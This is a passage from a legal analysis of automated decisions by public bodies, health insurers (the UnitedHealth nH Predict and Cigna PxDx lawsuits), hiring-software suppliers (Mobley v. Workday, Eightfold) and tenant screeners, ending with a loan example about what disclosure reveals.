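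When the Italian judges set their conditions in 2019, there was no national framework for algorithmic decisions by public bodies, and Galetta and Pinotti (2023) still found none. Parliament has since been more cautious than the court. Article 14 of Law 132 of September 2025 allows public authorities to use artificial intelligence only to support their decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for them. A simple program that ranks teachers by fixed rules may not count as artificial intelligence, in which case the 2019 conditions would still be the main limit on it.

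Britain has moved the other way. The permission in its 2025 data act extends to public bodies, but the act only relaxes data protection law. If another statute requires a named official to be satisfied of something, a department that automates the decision must still show that this official, or an authorised substitute, was satisfied.

The wider contract exception that EU governments proposed in June 2026 would help public bodies less, because claiming unemployment benefit or asking for a tax waiver does not involve entering into a contract. An agency would usually still need a law that authorises the automated decision.

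### If the software were always right

If an agency's software never made a mistake, no one could object that its results were wrong, and most of the complaints about Robodebt and MiDAS would disappear. A legislature can also remove this objection by changing the law, without improving the software. If Parliament had made average income the legal test, the woman in the example would have legally owed A$5,525, and the calculation would have been correct even though the rule was harsh and arguably absurd.

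Even if a system were perfect, the right to a hearing would survive, though probably in a weaker form. American courts decide how much procedure is due partly by weighing the risk of error, so a long hearing would be harder to justify. But the system would still need the facts, and often only the person affected has them. In the Michigan batch, 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. People would also need notice so they could pay, object that the law itself is invalid, or show that the system is not perfect after all. An ordinary statute cannot abolish the right to a hearing where the constitution protects it, as it does in the United States.

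If an agency had no power to delegate a decision to software, the decision is invalid however accurate the software is. Kerr's example of an act with no legal effect was a tax demand from a dog catcher. The demand would still have no effect if the dog catcher had calculated the tax correctly. This is the only one of the three objections that better technology cannot address, but it is often the easiest to fix, because a legislature can authorise the software in a single section of a statute.

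For discretionary powers, the meaning of perfect accuracy is unclear. Two conscientious officials could disagree about whether it is fair to waive Pintarich's interest and both act lawfully. A program might predict what most officials would do, but the statutory test is whether the Commissioner, or someone acting for the Commissioner, is satisfied in this case.

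## Promises that a person will decide: health insurers

A private insurer does not usually need a statute's authorization to let software make decisions. But if it told customers that a clinician would decide and then let software do it, they can sue over the broken promise. They do not have to show that automation is wrong in itself or that the software decided badly. In early 2025, two federal judges let such claims go forward, one against UnitedHealth and one against Cigna. Both insurers deny the allegations.

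### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, of Wisconsin, went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. He had Medicare Advantage, a private plan that provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for older people. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) confirms that the insurer stopped covering his care after the hospital stay and that appeals followed. Lokken has since died, and his estate leads *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a proposed class action that began in November 2023.

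UnitedHealth wrote in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care. The plaintiffs allege that it used a program called nH Predict instead, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The program compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much care the patient will need. The plaintiffs say that employees had to follow the estimate or risk losing their jobs, whatever the patient's own doctor recommended. They say the same of the doctors who review claims for the insurer in the parties' joint *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), so they could still dispute a refusal that a doctor had signed.

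UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest reply in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the memorandum, the company's subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not refuse it. They send doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all doctors, who decide without relying on nH Predict. The program estimates, for example, how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility and what help they will need at home, so that staff can plan the discharge.

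The coordinators also use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be there. If the program estimates 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 17, a doctor may still make a real decision, but the software has influenced the timing of the review. That alone probably would not break a promise about who decides. The influence would matter more if the plaintiffs could show that doctors nearly always ended cover on the predicted date.

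The wording also helps UnitedHealth, because the care coordinators are arguably "clinical services staff". The company might therefore have kept its promise even if a nurse made the final decision. The plaintiffs will need evidence that the staff had no real choice.

### Why only the contract claims survived

Medicare Advantage members must normally appeal a refusal through four levels before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had finished. Judge John Tunheim excused them from this requirement in February 2025. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the end, so that nobody could complete the process. Some patients had gone without care and become sicker or died, and later payment could not undo that harm.

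Federal law was a bigger obstacle to the claims themselves. Medicare's standards displace state law on the same subject, except for laws on licensing and insurers' solvency. Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims for this reason:

- The unjust enrichment claim would have required him to decide what UnitedHealth should have paid for, which Medicare rules already govern.
- The claim of insurance bad faith would have required him to decide whether it was reasonable to use nH Predict.
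- Three claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes would have applied state standards for handling claims where federal standards already exist.

The judge let the plaintiffs proceed with their claim for breach of contract and a related claim for breach of the duty of good faith that the law adds to contracts. He reasoned that he could decide both by only comparing what UnitedHealth did with what it had written. In June 2025 he confirmed that the plaintiffs could sue only over the terms of the plan documents.

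The court therefore cannot consider whether nH Predict is any good. Whether UnitedHealth kept its promise depends on whether a doctor was free to make the decision, not on how good the decision was.

UnitedHealth still argues that the contract cannot be separated from Medicare law. It asked Tunheim to reconsider on the grounds that he would have to assess its compliance with federal rules to resolve the remaining claims. He refused, but the company has kept the defence. The argument has some force because the documents do not define what it means for a doctor to "make" a decision, and a judge who looked for an answer in federal rules on medical review would be doing what Tunheim said he could avoid. He can avoid this if the evidence shows that doctors had no say at all, but it will be harder if they had some.

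### What is a broken promise worth?

If a doctor would have refused the same claim, the member has lost a review but not any care she was entitled to, and it is hard to put a price on a lost review.

In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs mainly argue that every member overpaid, because members would not have paid as much for their plans had they known that software would replace the promised review. This theory suits a class action because the court would not have to re-examine each patient's medical needs. Alternatively, they claim ordinary compensation for the breach.

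UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) points out that many members pay no premium. It also invokes the filed rate doctrine, which bars common-law challenges to rates that a regulator has approved. The federal Medicare agency approves the rates for these plans. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed the company to add this defence on 1 September 2026. She did not decide whether it would succeed.

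The case is still far from trial. By August 2026 no witness to the facts had given a deposition, although the court had ordered UnitedHealth to disclose a wide range of records. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, set a deadline of 31 December for asking the court to certify a class and a date of December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. In September Elkins extended one deadline and told the parties to propose new dates for others, so the timetable may slip.

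### The medical director's button

Cigna's policies were more specific, stating that "a Medical Director" would determine whether care was medically necessary. The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* allege that a system called PxDx made this decision instead, by picking out treatments that did not match pre-set criteria so that doctors could refuse them in batches. Because their coverage came through employee benefit plans governed by a federal law called ERISA, they sued for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run a plan in its members' interests and according to its terms.

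Cigna replied that a medical director had made each decision, since the plaintiffs themselves alleged that doctors used PxDx to refuse the claims. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He assumed that he should defer to Cigna's interpretation of its policies as far as the law allows, but still held that it conflicted with their plain language, because it would in effect let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

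Drozd's ruling goes further than the UnitedHealth ruling, in which Tunheim did not have to say how much a doctor must do. Drozd did not say exactly how much either, but he ruled that a doctor's formal approval is not enough. A policyholder whose insurer approves 400 refusals a day could use this reasoning if the policy promises a doctor's decision.

The ruling also shows how easily individual plaintiffs can lose their claims. A Cigna doctor stated under oath that PxDx refusals always generate a particular kind of letter, and that three of the six plaintiffs had never received one. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd dismissed their claims about PxDx. A fourth plaintiff had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx. Most of his claims were too late, but his fiduciary claim survived because he may not have actually known what Cigna was doing until he read about it in 2023.

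Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for the refused benefits because they had not identified plan terms that covered their treatment, but he let them try again. The fiduciary claim can still lead to an order that Cigna change how it handles claims, which could help future patients more than the plaintiffs.

Cigna (2025) denied in its May answer that PxDx is an "algorithm". The denial may matter less than it seems, because deciding claims by a simple list of billing codes would also break a promise that a medical director will decide them. In June 2025 Drozd issued a *Scheduling Order* for the next stages of the case.

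Humana faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict, *Barrows v. Humana*, which members of its Medicare Advantage plans filed in Kentucky in December 2023. Even a judge who agreed with Tunheim would have to examine Humana's own documents first, because Humana members cannot rely on promises made by UnitedHealth or Cigna.

### A hundred hours of review

Cigna's doctors reportedly refused 300,000 claims over two months (about 42 working days), spending 1.2 seconds on each. That is 100 hours in total, or less than two and a half hours per working day for all of the company's doctors combined. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 75 doctors full-time for the two months.

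The average of 1.2 seconds may not describe how anyone worked, since a doctor who spent 20 minutes on a batch of 1,000 claims would have the same average. In those 20 minutes she could check that the system had applied the right rule and perhaps open a few files, but she could not consider each patient's case.

Cigna might argue that some refusals need no more than this, such as when it never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis. The rules may reflect a doctor's judgment, since Cigna's former chief medical officer, Alan Muney, helped develop PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. But helping to write a rule is different from deciding about a patient whose claim the rule later flags. The figures are also unproven, and Cigna has called the ProPublica report behind them "misleading and inflammatory".

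### Nine out of ten appeals

The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of refusals are reversed on appeal. This does not mean that 90% of all refusals were wrong, because most people may never appeal. Two invented insurers, each with 10,000 refusals and 100 appeals, show how little the figure reveals about the rest:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 9,000 |
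| Appeals against wrong refusals (all succeed) | 90 | 90 |
| Correct refusals | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals against correct refusals (all fail) | 10 | 10 |
| Reversal rate on appeal | 90% | 90% |
| Share of all refusals that were wrong | 10% | 90% |

Patients with good cases may be much more likely to appeal than patients with bad ones, or all patients may be equally likely to appeal, perhaps because most are too ill or confused to judge their chances. Both patterns are plausible, and the reversal rate doesn't show which one holds at a given insurer. To find out, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. Michigan's unemployment agency did something similar when it reviewed its unappealed fraud findings.

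A reversal may not prove that the original denial was wrong. The patient may have sent in new records, or the insurer may have stopped contesting a claim it still thought was invalid. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth pays claims that reach the late stages of appeal to keep them out of court. If that is true, some of the reversals are tactical, which weakens the 90% figure as evidence that nH Predict is inaccurate. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says the figure appears to cover the whole Medicare Advantage market, not just its own plans.

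A US Senate report found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company started using the contractor naviHealth and the program nH Predict in 2019, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The rate covers all such claims, whether or not anyone appealed. But UnitedHealth started using the contractor and the program at the same time, so the increase could be due to naviHealth's staff and their instructions.

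The contract claims depend on who made the decisions, which none of these figures shows. A high error rate might make it more believable that nobody was reading the files, but careless doctors could also produce one.

### Rewriting the promise

*AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) treats the UnitedHealth case as a dispute over whether the insurer kept its contractual promises. An insurer that takes this view could protect itself by removing the sentence about physicians from next year's documents, or by adding that it "may use automated tools to decide claims". Members who had the old documents could still sue over past refusals, but new members would have little to enforce.

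The loss would be serious for Medicare Advantage members, because Tunheim held that federal law displaces most of the alternatives. Federal rules would still require the insurer to consider a patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. But the patient would mostly have to rely on the appeals process that the plaintiffs say UnitedHealth has made useless.

A statute can close this gap, because an insurer cannot escape it by rewriting its policies. Even before the current lawsuits, section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code allowed only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd let some of the Cigna plaintiffs sue over this rule too. He reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot decide it themselves or even supervise the software.

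Cigna objected that ERISA displaces state laws that relate to employee benefit plans. ERISA makes an exception for laws that regulate insurance, and Drozd held that the California rule qualifies because it changes what insurers and customers may agree to. For example, a Californian can no longer get a lower premium by accepting a policy that lets software decide what is medically necessary.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids an insurer's software to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. It also requires the clinician who decides to consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Under the older rule, an insurer could argue that the doctor who clicked to approve a refusal had made the decision. That argument is much weaker when the law also specifies what the doctor must consider. However, SB 1120 does not set a minimum time for reviewing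 each patient's case.

State laws like this leave out many patients. They generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. They may not protect Medicare Advantage members either. If other courts follow Tunheim, federal standards will probably displace a state rule about who may refuse these members' care, just as they displaced the state rules on reasonable claims handling. A 64-year-old Californian with an ordinary insurance policy could then have a legal right to a clinician's decision and lose it on joining a Medicare Advantage plan at 65, unless the new insurer had promised that a clinician would decide.

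## When the software supplier is liable too: hiring and tenant screening

A rejected job applicant usually knows which employer turned him down but not how the employer decided, and a single rejection proves little. After a hundred rejections, he may notice that all the employers used the same software and sue its supplier.

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a California company that supplies business software to more than 10,000 companies, but did not sue any of the employers that used its software. His case has become the main American test of whether a software supplier can be liable for discrimination in hiring. It has produced several important rulings, but no court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate against anyone.

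### A hundred applications

Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. According to federal judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), he alleges that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. He alleges that one of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He also alleges that he applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

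The timing of the 1:50 a.m. email suggests that nobody read the Unum application. It is good evidence of an automated decision but weaker evidence that Workday's AI made it. In a brief opposing Mobley's later request for a collective action, Workday (2025) explained that employers can set their own automatic rules. For example, an employer could, without any AI, reject everyone who is unwilling to relocate and have the email go out at once or some time later.

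Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 and let him rewrite it. In July 2024 she allowed part of the new version to proceed. Federal law also covers employment agencies, but she held that Workday was not one, because an agency finds candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. He argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but that knowledge does not establish intent. He may ask to revive these claims if discovery turns up evidence of intent.

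His disparate impact claims survived. For these he needs to show that a specific practice puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, but does not have to prove intent. Lin thought that a hundred rejections by companies in different industries, together with his allegations about biased training data, made this plausible. She compared his record to a hundred similar applicants all being rejected by one employer.

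If one in 100 applicants gets each job, someone with average chances would fail to get any of 100 jobs about 37% of the time. Mobley says he was rejected at the screening stage, which more people normally pass. If one in ten passes, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is only about 1 in 38,000. But this calculation is generous to Mobley because it treats his applications as independent, even though they all came from the same person. A weakness in his CV unrelated to race, age or disability could explain every rejection, whereas a hundred different applicants would be unlikely to share it. His record of rejections was enough to get past a motion to dismiss, but to win he will need data about many other people.

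### The age-discrimination collective

Four more applicants over forty joined Mobley, and on 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim go ahead as a collective action. The group consists of people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the only immediate consequence is that these people receive notice of the lawsuit. They have to opt in to join the case, and after more discovery Workday can ask Lin to break up the group.

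At this stage Mobley needed little more than plausible allegations that the group's members were in a similar position. Workday objected that employers configure the software differently and that many leave its AI features off. Judge Lin replied that the group excludes people whose applications the AI never assessed, and that the court can decide for everyone else together whether the AI puts older applicants at a disadvantage.

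Workday also pointed out that some applicants were not qualified for every job, and that some had received interviews or even been hired. Lin did not think this mattered yet, because an applicant who wants the court to stop a discriminatory practice only has to show that she could not compete on equal terms, not that she would have been hired. If she wants compensation for a lost job, her qualifications will matter a great deal.

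What counts as being denied a recommendation remains unsettled. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" score could count as a denial, but left the parties to discuss whether anything less than "strong" did. In July 2025 she expanded the case to include AI features from HiredScore, which Workday had acquired the year before.

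The case is often associated with 1.1 billion applications. *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), an essay by the law scholar Cheng-chi (Kirin) Chang in the Stanford Law Review Online, describes the collective as bringing together that many "processed" applications. But the 2025 order quotes Workday's brief as stating that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday". The figure therefore counts rejections and is much larger than the number of people who could join. It includes younger applicants and applications to employers that did not use the AI, and it counts some people many times. For example, if applicants averaged ten rejections each and 40% of them were over forty, the 1.1 billion rejections would come from 110 million people, of whom 44 million were over forty, before leaving out those whom the AI never assessed.

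Workday used the figure to argue that the group was too large to notify. Lin called the figure a rough estimate that ignored the limits on the group, and added that "[a]llegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

### The rulings of 2026

In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal law on age discrimination lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Lin rejected this argument on 6 March, according to HR Dive (2026). She dismissed the claims under California law because the plaintiffs had not connected the rejections to California. She also dismissed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma because the plaintiff had not explained how the software could disadvantage her. The plaintiffs could try again on both points. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (Bussing, 2026) concluded that the order changed little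 and that the case would continue.

Three weeks later the plaintiffs filed a new complaint, alleging that Workday designs and runs its screening tools at its California headquarters and that such tools can infer illness from signs like medical leave. On 22 June Lin let both claims proceed. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that in the same ruling she threw out a race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and a claim that Workday discriminates when it uses the tools to hire its own staff. The plaintiffs had added these two claims without permission, so she did not decide whether they had merit.

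The June ruling also makes Workday easier to sue under California law. Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable. Lin disagreed, relying on the California Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Raines*, which makes a company directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. Applicants who sue Workday under this law therefore do not have to prove a separate case against each employer.

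Workday wanted the Ninth Circuit to review the age-law question before the case ended. In July, Lin refused to allow an early appeal. It would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), because discovery was under way and she had already provisionally approved the collective. Workday can still raise the question on appeal after a final judgment.

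Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge ruled in May that Workday's bias-testing data is privileged. The plaintiffs will therefore probably need to produce their own statistics.

### How a supplier becomes an agent

Mobley's case depends on treating Workday as its customers' legal agent. The federal laws against discrimination based on race, age and disability apply to employers, and each defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.

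Workday argued that these words make only employers liable for what their agents do, not the agents themselves. It relied on *Miller*, a Ninth Circuit decision that individual supervisors are not personally liable. Lin held that Workday had raised the argument too late, but she also explained why she would have rejected it. She reasoned that *Miller* was meant to protect individual employees with limited resources, which Workday is not, and that the plain language of the statutes forbids "any agent" of an employer to discriminate.

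She then had to decide what makes an outside company an agent. Appeals courts elsewhere in the country had held companies liable when an employer gave them one of its traditional functions, such as hiring or running a pension plan. In one case, *Spirt*, a retirement plan's administrator used mortality tables that gave women lower payments than men. Lin thought it would make no sense to let the administrator avoid liability by selling the employer software that did the same calculation. She looked at the function the employer had handed over, regardless of whether a person or a program performed it.

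Screening applicants is clearly a traditional function of employers. The remaining step in the argument is that Workday's software took part in the screening and was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". Lin contrasted the software with a spreadsheet. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's supplier would not be an agent, because the employer made the whole decision. A company whose email program delivered the rejections would not be an agent either.

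Workday's own advertising helped Mobley. Its website promised to reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". In court, Workday compares its product to Microsoft Word and argues that employers can read every application, ignore the AI's output and choose the conditions for any automatic rejection. This resembles Perplexity's successful argument that the customer, not the supplier, was accessing Amazon. In June 2026 a spokesperson told HR Dive that Workday's tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

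If the evidence confirms this, Workday may be able to show that employers never handed over the decision. But showing that the software cannot reject anyone by itself would not be enough, because Lin held in her 2025 order that a supplier can take part in a decision by scoring applicants, even if a person at the employer makes the final choice.

She had a practical reason for wanting suppliers to be liable. At a hearing, she asked Workday about a hypothetical supplier that deliberately builds a tool to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers that use it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening, so if the supplier were not liable either, nobody would be.

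### Can an employer control a model it cannot inspect?

The agency argument is weakest on control. In ordinary agency law, an agent acts under the principal's control, but an employer cannot see how Workday's model reaches its scores. Lin did not test this point in her July 2024 order. She considered what employers had delegated, and mentioned control only to explain why *Miller* does not protect Workday. She noted that nobody had alleged that customers controlled Workday closely. This helped Mobley at the time, because there is less need to hold an agent liable if its principal controls it closely. But Workday could cite the same passage to argue that it is not an agent.

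Chang replies that agency law requires the principal to have a right to control the agent, but not to use it. According to the Restatement, a person can be an agent even if the principal may not direct her professional judgment. A company that hires a lawyer to negotiate a lease can tell her what rent it will accept and can dismiss her, but it does not supervise every legal judgment she makes. Employers keep similar powers over Workday. They can end the contract, switch off or adjust features, audit the results and overrule the software on a particular applicant. They have handed over only the moment-to-moment screening, an arrangement Chang calls "Functional Control Inversion".

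This is a good answer to the complaint that the model is opaque, since an employer cannot inspect a human recruiter's mind either. It is less useful for identifying which suppliers are agents. The customer of a simple candidate database can also cancel the contract, change the settings and ignore the results, yet Chang agrees that the database's supplier is not an agent. Control therefore does little to distinguish between suppliers, and in practice Chang's test depends on how much of the decision the supplier makes.

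The Restatement also requires that a principal be able to give the agent instructions while the agent is working. An employer may be able to tell the software to ignore graduation dates, but not to stop favouring a writing style that is more common among young people, particularly if the employer does not know that the software favours it. A court that applied this requirement would have to look at the contracts and at what the software's settings allow.

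If employers have full control, as Workday insists, that helps to show that they did not delegate their decisions, but it also makes it easier to argue that they control Workday. The company could answer that employers control their own hiring but have no say in how it builds its software. The plaintiffs need evidence that employers keep the right to instruct Workday but leave much of the screening to its software. Employers normally use human recruiters this way, so delegation and control are at least compatible.

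### The dispute over *Loper Bright*

In April 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination laws, supported Mobley's theory in a brief. That June, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* ended forty years of courts deferring to federal agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes. In January 2025, under a new administration, the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring.

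According to Chang, many lawyers assume these changes undermine the theory that Workday is an agent. Chang disagrees and seems to be right, because Lin based that part of her 2024 ruling on the words of the statutes and on earlier cases, not on deference to the EEOC. Under *Loper Bright*, judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves, and under *Darden*, an older Supreme Court decision, they must give an undefined legal term its usual common-law meaning. This makes it harder to dismiss the word "agent" as an accident of drafting. But it also creates a problem for Mobley, because the common-law meaning includes control, which Lin has not examined closely.

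Workday has used *Loper Bright* to challenge a different part of the case, the right of job applicants to bring disparate impact claims under the age law. A 2017 decision by the same district court had recognised this right, and Workday argued that the decision rested on deference to the EEOC. In March 2026 Lin held that it did not. She added that courts may still follow an agency's interpretation when they find it persuasive, and that the EEOC's longstanding view on applicants was persuasive.

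This is probably Workday's best chance on appeal. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that the age law does not give applicants this right. If the Ninth Circuit agreed, the nationwide age collective would have no claim left. Mobley could still pursue his race and disability claims, and the plaintiffs would still have their claims under California law.

Chang also finds support in California regulations of October 2025, which define an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function through an automated system. Chang argues that Lin, the regulators and Mobley's lawyers all reached the same rule independently, and that this is strong evidence for the theory. The regulations help applicants who sue under California law, but they came after Lin's ruling and closely follow its wording. Mobley's lawyers could also be expected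 to repeat reasoning that had already worked for them. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than Chang suggests, and a federal appeals court will have to interpret the federal statutes for itself.

### Tenant screening

Landlords also buy software to screen applicants, and one supplier has gone to trial. *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* concerned a mother who wanted her severely disabled son to move into her flat in 2016. CoreLogic's screening product reported to the landlord's staff that it had found a disqualifying criminal record, which was an old shoplifting charge that had not led to a conviction. The landlord turned the son down, and the plaintiffs argued that this kind of screening had a disparate impact on Black and Latino applicants.

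In 2019 a federal judge in Connecticut refused to dismiss the claim against CoreLogic, for reasons similar to those Lin later gave. After a trial, the same judge ruled for CoreLogic on this point in 2023. The evidence showed that the landlord had chosen which kinds of offences counted, how far back to look and what to do with the results. CoreLogic had therefore not made the flat unavailable, which is what the Fair Housing Act forbids. The plaintiffs appealed to the Second Circuit, so the outcome there is worth checking before relying on the trial ruling.

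Workday hopes to prove, as in the 2023 case, that its customers set the criteria and made the decisions themselves. Mobley could get past a motion to dismiss by alleging that employers handed over their decisions, but he will lose on this point if the evidence shows otherwise. The two cases involve different laws, however. The employment laws define employers to include their agents, while the Fair Housing Act does not define landlords that way, so the judge in Connecticut mainly had to decide who had denied the son a home.

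The CoreLogic company in that case, now called SafeRent, was also sued over a score it calculated with its own formula. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, was refused a flat after receiving a low score. She and others alleged that the formula disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied heavily on credit history and ignored the vouchers, which pay much of the rent. In July 2023, less than a week after the CoreLogic decision, a federal judge in Massachusetts let the housing discrimination claim proceed even though SafeRent was not the landlord.

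SafeRent then settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless independent experts had validated the score. The court approved the deal in November 2024. Because the case settled, no trial established how much landlords depended on the score or whether it was discriminatory.

The difference between the products may explain the results better than any disagreement between the judges. In Connecticut the landlord chose which categories triggered a warning, while in Massachusetts landlords received a score based on factors SafeRent had chosen. But the rulings came at different stages, and SafeRent might have won the Massachusetts case too if it had gone to trial with evidence that landlords often ignored its scores.

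### Eightfold and credit-reporting law

Applicants don't have to argue that the supplier was the employer's agent if another law applies to the supplier directly. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court on 20 January 2026, job applicants are suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. They allege that Eightfold used AI to build reports on them without their knowledge or consent. According to HR Dive, they claim it gathered personal information from unverified sources and ranked candidates by their "likelihood of success".

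The federal act covers more than credit. A company that assembles information about people so that others can decide whether to hire them may count as a consumer reporting agency. If so, it must follow reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate, show people their files on request and investigate errors they point out. The plaintiffs must prove that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, but they do not have to prove that an employer delegated a decision to it, or that older or Black applicants did worse.

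Chang suggests that the lawyers chose this law because Eightfold only makes recommendations to human recruiters, which makes it harder to portray as an agent. That may be part of the reason, but they may also have wanted to avoid Mobley's difficulties. Three years after he sued, he was still arguing about which of his claims could proceed and had not proved any disparity.

But credit-reporting law would not solve Mobley's problem. Eightfold could meet these duties by showing every applicant an accurate report and correcting every mistake, even if its rankings consistently put people over forty at the bottom. The law would mainly help someone ranked low because the software had confused her with another person or invented a gap in her career.

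### A database, a ranking and an automatic rejection

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for one job. It could use any of three products to deal with them.

A recruiter using a searchable database might type "forklift licence" and get the 80 applications that contain those words. The supplier did not help choose that criterion, so it is in the same position as the maker of Lin's spreadsheet. If the search misses an applicant who wrote "lift truck certificate" instead, the employer has chosen a poor search term. The supplier's position changes if the database also ranks the 80 candidates by estimated suitability.

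A ranking puts all 500 applicants in order but rejects nobody. If the recruiter reads every application and often picks people from the lower half, the ranking is decision support. If she reads the top 50 and rejects the other 450, the ranking has in effect determined who is rejected, although the supplier can truthfully say she was free to read on. Chang would call the supplier an agent in the second case but not in the first. But the supplier may not know how the recruiter uses the ranking. The credit agency SCHUFA has the same problem in Europe, where its legal position depends on how strongly banks rely on its scores.

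Lin's approach would cover more rankings. Her definition of the collective includes applicants whom the AI ranked unfavourably if the employer received the result, even without proof that the recruiter followed it. She adopted this definition only to decide who should be notified of the lawsuit. At trial, the plaintiffs will have to show that the rankings caused a disparity, which will be difficult if recruiters mostly ignored them.

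Whether a supplier is liable for automatic rejections depends on where the rule came from. If the employer tells the software to reject everyone without a forklift licence, the software is only applying the employer's rule, even if it rejects 420 people in a second. Lin would treat this like the spreadsheet too. If the software instead rejects everyone below a score calculated by the supplier's model, the supplier has taken part in the decision even if the employer chose the cut-off, because the model's scores determine which applicants fall below it.

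The employer can be liable in all three cases, because it remains responsible for its own hiring. A contract may require either the employer or the supplier to reimburse the other, but this affects only how the two companies share the cost. If an employer downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers, Chang thinks the employer will usually be the only party an applicant can sue, because the model's publisher never agreed to act on the employer's behalf.

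## Finding out how the system decided: disclosure and explanation

A job applicant who gets a rejection at 1:50 a.m. can guess that nobody read his application, but he cannot tell why the software turned him down. The employer has the settings and the records of who viewed each application, and the supplier has the model. Some suppliers keep their method secret even from their customers, so the organisation that made the decision may be unable to explain it either. The humanities grant holders could show how DOGE had picked grants to cancel only after a court made the government produce the prompts and ChatGPT's answers.

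### One refused loan

The information a person needs to see depends on what she wants to prove. Suppose a bank refuses Marta a loan. Under its lending policy, applicants need 600 points and lose 40 for each payment they missed in the past two years. A programmer mistakenly set the software to look back three years. Marta missed one payment 30 months ago, so she scores 580 when she should have scored 620.

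If the bank gave her a general account of its logic, she would learn which factors count and roughly how much. She could object if the bank used a factor it shouldn't, such as her nationality. But the account would describe the bank's policy, including the two-year limit, so she would not discover the mistake.

Knowing why the bank refused her would help her more. If the bank told her that the missed payment had lowered her score by 40 points, she could point out that the payment was too old to count. She would also notice if it was somebody else's.

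The source code, the instructions that programmers write, would show that the program looks back 36 months instead of 24. Reading the code is the best way to check whether software follows a fixed rule, and one reading covers every applicant. The code would not show what data the bank held about Marta. If the bank used a model that had learned from past loans, the code might also reveal little without the model's learned numerical weights.

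Records of human review would show whether an employee opened the applicant's file, how long he kept it open, and whether he could have approved the loan despite the score. These details establish who made the decision, but they may not reveal the mistake, since a conscientious employee could have trusted the same wrong score.

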